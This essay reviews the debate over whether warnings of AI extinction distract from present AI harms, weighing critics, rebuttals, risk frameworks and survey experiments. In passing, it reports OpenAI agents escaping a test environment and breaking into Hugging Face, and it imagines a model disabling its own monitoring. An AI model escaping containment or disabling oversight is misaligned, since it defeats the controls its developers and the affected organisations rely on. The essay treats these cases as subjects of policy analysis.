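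In Bender and Hanna's account, the misdirection starts when corporate laboratories publish papers that exaggerate what their systems can do, such as a 155-page Microsoft preprint that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claims about the model because the company will not describe its training data. People who fear a rogue machine then cite these papers, which draws regulators' attention to that fear. Bender and Hanna wanted officials to rely on peer-reviewed studies of the harm that automated systems do to poor families, for example, or through heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

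Their complaint about unverifiable claims is still strong, but their description of the technology has held up less well. They compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and called all-powerful machines a fantasy. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that regulators would have been wrong to ignore the possibility of an AI system doing serious damage by itself, though not that machines will take over.

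Some critics saw the same motive in the companies' dealings with Europe. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* reported reactions to the extinction statement on the day it came out. A week earlier, Sam Altman had said that OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of a draft law that would require it to publish summaries of the copyrighted material in its training data. Bender was not surprised that companies with such worries wanted to change the subject. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought OpenAI wanted people to forget about issues such as consent to the use of data and the legality of its systems. Altman's conduct fits their theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that he feared extinction and disliked a rule that would expose his company to rivals and lawsuits.

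In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) made a different objection to the editorial, arguing that an influential journal must consider what happens if it is wrong and that *Nature* had not. If its editors persuade people to stop discussing a real danger, the loss could be enormous. Critics can answer that silence about present harms also hurts people, but the two errors would have to be weighed against each other, and a call to stop discussing catastrophe does not do that.

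### Who decides what counts as harm

In their reply to the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell also challenged the authority of the people who wrote it. According to the summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations" that deploy automated systems, so the four wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. In their view, a letter about "powerful digital minds" moves responsibility from companies to machines. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they accuse the letter's writers of letting "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow its sensible recommendations.

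In the passage that Axbom (2023) reproduces, the four also objected to the Future of Life Institute's picture of the future, which they associated with enhanced posthumans who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute at the time. On this view, the people deciding which dangers everyone should fear have never been wrongly arrested or underpaid because of an algorithm.

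*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández et al., 2024) compared research on the harms of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products, with the concerns of leading international AI initiatives. It found a "visibility gap": researchers had documented a wide range of harms to individuals, societies and the natural world, while the initiatives concentrated on abstract and mostly hypothetical issues. This gap does not show that concern about extinction led officials to overlook the documented harms, since governments neglected many of the people affected before officials had heard of superintelligence.

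Jecker and colleagues conclude that those who shape AI policy should work with the communities that experience the harms and amplify their proposals. The complaint that these communities were not consulted does not depend on whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention or money from present harms. Even if spending on product harms had never fallen, people who lost benefits because of a welfare algorithm could still object that nobody asked them what safety means.

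People who fear a catastrophe can make the same complaint. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who is sceptical of the extinction forecasts, told The Irish Times in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who carry most of the risk are not making the decisions, and compared AI executives to the bankers of 2008. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% has even more reason to make this complaint.

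### The critique in 2026

Bender held the same view three years later. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC in May 2026 that company warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" and drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Others had changed the argument in response to events, mostly after Coxon's resignation in September.

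The critics largely gave up the charge of bad faith. A contributor to Fortune (2024) had described the story of an AI "about to kill us all" as a pretence by technology companies that wanted to look important. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), published two days after Coxon's post, the sceptic Gary Marcus accepted that at least some people at the companies believe the story. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), also thought that Coxon and Evan Hubinger had spoken in good faith. This makes the critique easier to defend, because critics now need to show only that talk of catastrophe has bad consequences, not that it is deceptive.

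Marcus thinks the worst consequence of a decade of warnings is that AI companies have become richer and more powerful, because investors add billions every time somebody says that AI will kill us all. The people who give the warnings have themselves raised perhaps a billion dollars, and in his view none of the safety work they funded has solved the central problem. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he adds that the warnings drowned out calmer predictions and persuaded the government that the technology was worth trying to seize.

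Marcus opposes light regulation. In an interview on 5 October, he warned that AI would cost lives. According to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, he thought that the White House's reliance on self-policing left infrastructure vulnerable. A major attack on infrastructure is a catastrophic risk, so Marcus's disagreement is only with forecasts of extinction. He would agree with many proponents of the neglectedness argument about what governments should prevent.

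Ball is more concerned with how people describe accidents. In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many newspapers reported that a model had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that the safeguards against hacking were off, that engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and that OpenAI lacked proper security. He argues that talk of a rogue machine excuses the company. He also cites the science-policy expert Jack Stilgoe's broader worry that claims about existential threats may hide real dangers, whether or not anybody intends it.

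Ball is right that the responsibility lies with OpenAI. He is less convincing when he says that the AI was not out of control, on the grounds that its operators could have switched it off if they had been paying attention. People who fear a loss of control expect it to begin roughly like this, with a capable system and inattentive staff. The computer scientist Cal Newport used the same attack to argue for a position between the two camps. He does not expect extinction, and thinks the realistic near-term danger is more "cyber mayhem", which the companies could avoid entirely.

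By October, Ball's complaint had shifted to expertise. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he asks why a 27-year-old's resignation set off a political scramble when Nick Bostrom and others had given the same warning for years. He answers that the industry has taught the public to see its members as uniquely able to understand what they build. Journalists assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Knowing how to train a model does not tell anyone how wars, epidemics or governments work, a point Marcus also makes. But it does give Coxon some authority on the narrower question of how carefully two of the companies behave.

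The present harms themselves have changed since 2023. Richards and colleagues had warned that a flawed AI system was more likely than a brilliant one to cause mass death, but their example, about automated nuclear weapons, was hypothetical. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic cites an actual case. According to a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft had already taken off to help intercept the ship when officials discovered the error. Marcetic also partly blames an AI targeting tool for an American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Staff had cut hours of checking to a few minutes because they assumed the tool would catch mistakes.

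He calls the debate about rogue agents and superintelligence beside the point because error-ridden systems are already doing immense harm and could start a war, though he does not dismiss either concern. The story of the ship does not fit the way both camps divide the subject, because it involves both an ordinary chatbot mistake, which belongs with product harms, and the risk of a war between the United States and China, which would be a catastrophe. A rule requiring officers to check a chatbot's claims before acting on them would address both.

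### Four alleged effects and the evidence for them

In 2025, Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction critique and examined the four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract people from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
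|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. | No evidence of it. ChatGPT probably drove up both the investment and the worry. | Not shown. |
| Executives dominate policy debate and press for self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement too. | Probably not. Executives already had money and influence. | It could, but companies in many industries resist regulation. |
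| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called his product's biased images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. | Probably not. OpenAI allegedly restricted what its staff could tell regulators. | Somewhat, if companies also played down present harms. |
| Politicians aim bills at future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes, and President Biden's order on AI covered bias and fraud. | The evidence points the other way. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. | In principle. |

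They answer the critics' other premise, that these effects would amount to distraction, by arguing that attention is not always a fixed quantity. They cite data collected by the blogger Erich Grunewald which suggest that interest in existential risk can raise interest in other risks. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about discrimination may want money spent on removing bias from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this would achieve nothing. Overall, they judge the critics' claims "largely unsupported".

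One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that Gebru and her co-authors criticized. The other six hold academic posts, and Uuk's affiliation does not make the analysis wrong. But it is a reason to check how well each piece of evidence supports the conclusions, and several pieces offer only weak support.

Google apologised after a public embarrassment, when it could not choose the subject, so the apology is weak evidence of what executives raise when they can. The complaint against OpenAI concerned agreements that allegedly kept staff from warning regulators about safety. A company could silence its staff about specific dangers and still speak freely about distant ones, so the complaint does not count against the critics. Swoboda and colleagues use a comparison with tobacco and energy companies to show that executives have always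 dominated policy debates. The comparison also creates a difficulty for them, because those companies played down the risks of their products. If that is normal, executives who publicise an extinction risk are doing something unusual that needs an explanation.

The California evidence is better, because it concerns actual laws, but it comes from a single state. The veto could also support the critics, because legislators had already spent time debating and passing the bill, and lost time is part of what critics complain about. But the same governor signed several bills on present harms that month, so the debate over catastrophic risk cannot have used up all the time available.

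The reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues also has a gap. They built it from the *Nature* editorial, Thorstad's blog and news reports of remarks by Gebru and others, and they say they did not aim for an exact account of any critic. They discuss Richards and colleagues only in a separate part of the paper, on whether humans could stop a dangerous machine in time. As a result, the argument from limited attention gets a few sentences, and the complaint that affected people have no say gets almost none. Their verdict is fair to the claim that the industry profits from fear, but it is weaker against the critique as a whole, because a shortage of evidence for distraction in 2025 does not show that none took place.

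### Whether the warnings are marketing

The accusation that warnings are a sales technique goes well beyond the charge of distraction. The technology critic Paris Marx makes it in the title of an essay, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Calo had already explained how the technique might work. Managers who hear that a machine could end the world conclude that it could transform their business, and they buy it for fear of being left behind. Politicians who hear the same warning decide that China must not build such a machine first, which makes them reluctant to regulate.

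A writer at the newsletter Big Technology replied in September 2026 that the warnings were a "massive failure" if anybody had meant them as marketing. AI was already unpopular in the United States, and politicians had seized on the latest warnings to demand hearings and pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public, and a pause would threaten both. The writer thought the warnings were good marketing only for the whistleblowers, who could expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Swoboda and colleagues had similarly argued that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation.

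The reply assumes that regulation hurts companies, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng disputes. According to CMSWire, he told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A costly licensing system would hurt small competitors far more than a company with a large legal department.

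Ng's theory could explain why an executive might support licences, but not warnings that lead to a pause, since stopping the most advanced training would hurt the largest companies most. It also does not fit Coxon, who accused his former employers by name and left before some of his shares would have vested. Véliz gives the most plausible account, that for some people the warnings may be a marketing strategy "at least in part". An executive can believe what he says and also notice that it impresses investors.

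Marcus's version requires only that warnings raise a company's value, which even sincere warnings can do. To support it, someone would need to show that investment grows faster after warnings than it would have without them. Rising investment alone is not enough, because new products would attract money anyway. The opposite prediction, that warnings will hurt the share sales, needs the same kind of evidence. Whether the warnings are true does not depend on their effect on share prices.

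### Industry figures who call extinction talk a distraction

Several leaders of AI companies have used the distraction critique themselves, which one would not expect if the companies wanted everyone to talk about extinction. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, considered such debates an "absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". Around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Gomez again contrasted doomsday scenarios with risks that he called immediate and tangible. Nick Clegg of Meta was still dismissing "futuristic" predictions in September 2024. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay with three others, is a vice president at Google.

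These men had interests of their own. A company about to release a powerful model benefits if legislators regard limits on such models as science fiction, while a company facing lawsuits over copyright or bias benefits if legislators are focused on risks decades away. Clegg called for full attention to current problems, but not necessarily for binding rules on them. Gebru and Bender do want binding rules, which would cost Meta a good deal of money.

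The industry's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which side is right, since a suspicious reader can find a commercial motive for either. They count against the simplest version of the critique, in which the whole industry promotes fear of extinction to draw attention away from its products. Critics would have a stronger case if they named the company, the rule it wanted to avoid and when it turned the discussion to extinction. The closest example they cite is OpenAI's threat to leave Europe, made a week before Altman signed the extinction statement.

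## The view that the two kinds of risk need not compete

Proponents of the neglectedness argument ask where additional funding should go, while critics who speak of distraction ask which cause has already lost funding. A third group, mostly academics who study AI policy, think both sides exaggerate how much the two kinds of risk compete for resources. Their reasons do not all support the same conclusion.

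In January 2018, Viktoriya Krakovna gave the simplest argument for this view on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2018). She described the funding for immediate and longer-term safety as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She thought few researchers were leaving other work for advanced AI safety, because the two subjects attract different people. People who care most about social justice tend to study algorithmic bias, while those who care most about the far future tend to study superintelligence. But Krakovna was describing a very small field, and a larger one may recruit more widely. Her point also doesn't apply to legislators, because both camps need time from the same ones.

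### Early choices and later ones

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" reconcile around their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) gave a more practical reason for the two groups to do so in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. Today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect the distant future, so anyone worried about that future should care about them. People who work on current problems can in turn use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study distant ones.

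Suppose a government sets up an agency to inspect hiring software, with the power to demand records and run its own tests. If a company later builds a model that could help design a pathogen, the government already has inspectors and legal powers. A government that had accepted companies' own assurances about their hiring software would have to create both in a hurry.

This reasoning favours work on present harms that produces something lasting, such as an agency or a legal precedent. A charity that helps one woman overturn a wrongful benefits decision may do a great deal of good, but little of it will last until 2040. Early choices can also be bad. Richards and colleagues complained that rules written for superintelligence fit other problems poorly, and an agency designed with hiring software in mind might handle superintelligence just as badly.

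### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the two camps misunderstand each other partly because the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions. Researchers can study today's systems or much more advanced ones, and effects that come soon or much later. They can focus on well-understood problems or speculative ones, and on harms of any size or only very large ones. Each is a matter of degree, and a researcher's answer to one need not determine the others.

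The court software that ProPublica investigated, for example, is existing technology, but it could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worked on such lasting effects of current systems and thought that researchers had neglected them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 does not fit the labels either. It involved an existing system and did immediate damage, yet an AI system escaping its makers' control had long been a standard example of a speculative, long-term worry.

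The labels can also make people talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that superhuman AI was no threat, because experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the danger so early.

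Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that clearer language cannot settle every dispute. Some people think they owe more to the living than to future generations, or more to the worst off than to everyone else. People also disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it. Timing has become a smaller part of the dispute since 2020, because Coxon and Hubinger speak of ten years or less. They and their critics now disagree mainly about how certain and how large a harm must be before it deserves priority.

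### Ranking the risks together

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) apply ordinary risk management, which plots each risk by its likelihood and impact. In their tentative chart, extinction by runaway AI is unlikely but would have an enormous impact, while biased decisions are almost certain and have a smaller impact overall. They argue that the response to each risk should be in proportion to its level, and that the responses should fit together. They compare this with a chemical company where one executive worries about spills and another about whether such a carbon-intensive business can survive. A competent board would deal with the spills while it planned to change the business.

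A company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Acknowledging the risk of extinction therefore doesn't commit anyone to spending much on it. Sætra and Danaher think critics could use this framework to argue that their opponents give extinction too much weight. The two sides could then examine whether attention is as scarce as critics believe.

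But a chemical company has one board, which can settle the argument and divide a single budget, while foundations, companies and governments each decide for themselves how to respond to AI. The chart also doesn't settle the most disputed fact, which is how likely extinction is. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would not put it among the unlikely events. And a donor who learns that both risks deserve a response still doesn't know which needs the next dollar more.

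### How smaller harms could add up

Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the most ambitious argument of the group in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, where she denies that existential risk and social harm are separate subjects. Geoffrey Hinton expressed the usual view, that they are separate, when he told CNN in 2023 that his worries differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

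In the usual account of an AI catastrophe, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence escaping human control. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society over time, until some event sets off a collapse from which it cannot recover.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
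|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage |
| How the damage spreads | Quickly, to almost every part of society | Through particular sectors, which then damage one another |
| How it ends | The system's power grows and nothing checks it | Society loses its ability to recover, and a shock brings it down |
| What governments should do | Control advanced AI centrally, with international monitoring and emergency plans | Have many regulators watch their own sectors and share what they find |

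The accumulative process begins with local damage, for example from a faulty trading program or a wave of convincing fake videos. The damage spreads because the economy, politics and the armed forces depend on one another, and it can grow as it spreads. One program's error may become another's input, and a government may answer resistance to surveillance with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance. Each round leaves institutions less able to correct the next fault, and beyond some threshold even a modest shock can cause a general collapse.

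Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals have turned insecure household devices into networks for attacking infrastructure.

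Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful for anyone to restore order easily. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

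Kasirzadeh's story connects the two subjects less than it first appears to. It includes an attack on the power grids of three continents and engineered pathogens, both of which would be on anybody's list of catastrophic risks. The social harms matter mainly because they make a terrible attack unrecoverable. That is still a good reason to care about them, since a country whose citizens trust one another would probably cope better with a long blackout.

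Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the world could never recover from one. Her weaker version, in which smaller harms add up to a catastrophe but not necessarily a permanent one, is therefore easier to believe.

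Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that regulators should develop ways to do so, including early-warning signs and computer simulations. Until they succeed, the hypothesis has no agreed threshold or probability. She sees no inherent reason to consider it less plausible than the decisive hypothesis. That may be right, but her story does not make the hypothesis more plausible.

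Kasirzadeh wants researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligence might fail. This would also change priorities among present harms. Disinformation and insecure devices would move up because they weaken a society's defences. A bank's unfair refusal to lend to one man probably would not, and Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms have no existential implications. Her argument gives little support to someone who objects to the refusal for the man's own sake.

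Some people who work on catastrophic risk have adopted the idea of accumulative risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, written for an AI safety textbook, list mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge among the accumulative risks. If they are right, some people who work on disinformation or employment policy are also working on existential risk, which is then less neglected than it appears from counting only specialists.

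### Measures that could serve both aims

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, which legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement. Sætra and Danaher think there is a slim chance that even hostile critics would join such an agreement on auditing algorithms or banning military uses of AI. Incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection are other possible areas of agreement.

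A duty to report incidents would make companies tell a regulator when a product does serious damage or nearly does. If parents in several cities complained that a chatbot had encouraged their children to harm themselves, the regulator could see a pattern that no single family could. The same duty would cover an AI agent that broke out of a test, so that other laboratories could fix the same weakness before a more capable system exploited it. Grey and Segerie cite a database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, but a public database can't include incidents that companies keep private. Reporting would help prevent the worst catastrophes only if smaller failures came first.

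Outside auditors can give hiring software pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, to detect discrimination that no applicant could see. They can also test whether an advanced model will help someone break into a power company's network. Both audits require a company to give outsiders access, but they need different experts, and a good result on one is no evidence about the other.

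Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake could sue the company whose program made it, even if she had never been its customer. A power company could sue after an AI agent shut down its network. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less once the damage exceeds what it owns. Compulsory insurance might help with moderate disasters, since insurers would charge more for riskier systems before anything went wrong. But no insurer could pay for a collapse like the one in Kasirzadeh's story.

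Whistleblower protection matters most when only employees know about a danger. One engineer might learn that her company's chatbot makes lonely customers more dependent on it and that managers have shelved a fix to protect revenue. Another might learn that managers ignored a test in which a model disabled its own monitoring. A law against dismissing or silencing them could help both, at little extra cost, provided that it covers more than warnings about catastrophe. Otherwise, the first engineer would still risk her job.

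### Where somebody still has to choose

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 12 evaluators and eight weeks before it releases a model, which gives it 96 person-weeks of work. Properly checking how the model talks to suicidal teenagers would take 60 person-weeks, and properly checking whether it can escape from a test environment would take another 60, so the company is 24 short. It can postpone the release, and probably should. If it refuses, and cannot find more people with the right skills in time, a manager has to decide which check to cut.

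Legislators face a similar choice when they list the risks that companies must test for. Each added risk gives companies another reason to oppose the bill, so a bill that lists three risks might pass where one that lists eight would fail. A law that covers only models trained with enormous computing power will miss a small program that screens job applicants, while a law about how products treat customers may miss a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

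A measure that serves one aim can damage the other. Kasirzadeh recommends central control over advanced AI to guard against decisive risks. Such control could concentrate power in a few governments and companies, which is one of the harms that Gebru and her co-authors object to. Kasirzadeh considers central control and distributed monitoring complementary, but somebody would still have to decide how much to centralise.

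### Complaints about common ground

Some critics reject the search for common ground. In a post that the website OODA Loop republished, Emily Bender objected that the idea of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics is ahistorical. Sætra and Danaher also quote her as saying that people who fear extinction are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. She sees those who fear extinction as powerful latecomers who overlook years of work by critics of AI. On this view, reconciliation would reward the people who caused the distraction.

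Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take both short-term and long-term risks seriously in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, but they want debate to concentrate on accountability rather than superintelligence. Their position shows that people can agree that every risk matters and still disagree about which should come first.

Proponents of the neglectedness argument can object that "do both" does not answer their question. If an extra researcher would do ten times as much good on catastrophic risk, a call for balance hides that difference. Measures that both camps like may also already have the most support, and so least need more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a further objection from engineers, that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague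 to build into a model.

Few researchers collaborate across the two fields. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the fields. Yet about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both, so researchers' interests overlap more than their collaborations suggest.

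Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers by how they dealt with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged, 72 papers as coexisting, 59 as trying to bridge the gap and 32 as confrontational. The 95.4% figure overstates the hostility between the fields, because a paper on biased lending counts as disengaged even if it had no reason to mention extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that coexistence lets people use the other camp's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do. For example, a company could advertise its bias audits while neglecting tests for dangerous abilities, or the reverse.

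They recommend joint work on problems that both fields already study, such as transparency and weak governance, and leave open whether the two communities could or should unite. Unequal funding may be an obstacle even to joint work. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) welcomed conferences that bring the fields together, but some thought that safety still dominated these events and that the attempts at bridging were superficial. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence". A partner that funds most of a joint project will probably also choose most of its research questions.

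## Whether worry about catastrophe reduces worry about present harms

Richards and colleagues argued that human attention is limited, and Jecker and colleagues argued that a biased algorithm looks trivial next to annihilation. If they are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about the harms AI is causing now. Researchers have tested this on individual readers, but there is much less evidence on whether editors, politicians and the public as a whole turn away from present harms.

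### The headline experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI and then asked them to rate its dangers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Study 1, on 1 February, had 3,000 Americans; Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, but this does not make them representative of either country.

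Each study had four groups. Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductory texts: one group's were about AI as a threat to human existence, another's about its immediate harms, and the third's about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

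Hoes and Gilardi measured concern in three ways. In Study 1, they used a "capability" question, which was how likely it was that AI would cause a harm or be capable of causing it. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and about impact, meaning how significant the harm would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

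The table gives the effect of reading the headlines about existential risk.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
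| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass that threshold by luck even if all were false. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

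As intended, people who read headlines about existential risk became more inclined to think AI could cause an existential disaster, but they did not become less inclined to think it could cause immediate harm. Belief in immediate harm rose in Study 1, and it rose in Study 3 by an amount that could be due to chance. The control group read nothing, so the rise may have happened because reading anything alarming about AI makes people more suspicious of it in general.

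Only the Study 2 result for impact favours the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as Jecker and colleagues would predict. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, which is not enough reason to dismiss the fall. But Study 3 had more participants and the same question, and its result was a small rise. A rough calculation from its p-value puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4.

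The gap between the two results is too large for chance to explain easily. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might matter, but the two scores are not enough to tell which. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, which would be very weak distraction.

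Hoes and Gilardi's title claims that existential risk narratives "do not distract". In their results section, they write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence that such narratives systematically distract people, and this wording fits the data better.

Their other main finding is that people worry more about immediate harms than about existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried" about present risks. They rated existential harms as less likely, and AI as less capable of causing them, but rated the impact of both kinds about the same. This is odd if one of the harms is the end of humanity, and the scale may explain it. Someone who gives misinformation an 8 can give extinction at most a 10, however much worse she thinks it would be. The ratings are therefore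 weak evidence of which problem people would want a government to tackle first.

The experiments also involved only a few minutes of reading. Critics are worried about years of coverage, and hundreds of headlines may have a different effect from five read in one sitting. Participants could also rate every harm highly, whereas an editor has one front page and a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings. Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, legislators or funders, so their results don't show how those people choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, counts the result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction critique about individuals, but treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

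At least one prominent critic of AI hype, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, accepted the finding. He called it a good opportunity to admit that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction of individuals from distraction among the coalitions that lobby on policy, and thought that the worry about coalitions had not come true either.

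### Five kinds of evidence from 2023

In late 2023 the blogger Erich Grunewald, whose data Swoboda and colleagues cite, looked at what had happened to present harms after warnings of extinction filled the news that spring. He works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He considered each of his five kinds of evidence weak alone but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction critique.

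Grunewald first looked at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with privacy, job losses, bias and fraud, and members of Congress introduced bills on present harms throughout that summer and autumn. Grunewald also reported evidence that favours the critics. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with the other harms, and Grunewald therefore gave the summit less weight than the executive order.

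He then looked at Google searches from January 2022 onwards. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had increased searches for everything to do with AI, so he used a simple causal model in which general interest in AI and interest in existential risk both affected the number of searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias. General interest in AI also affected interest in existential risk. He held general interest constant to estimate how much interest in existential risk raised or lowered searches for such topics.

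The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic normally vary. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would take a topic from its median level of interest to about the 62nd percentile.

| Search topic | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
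| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
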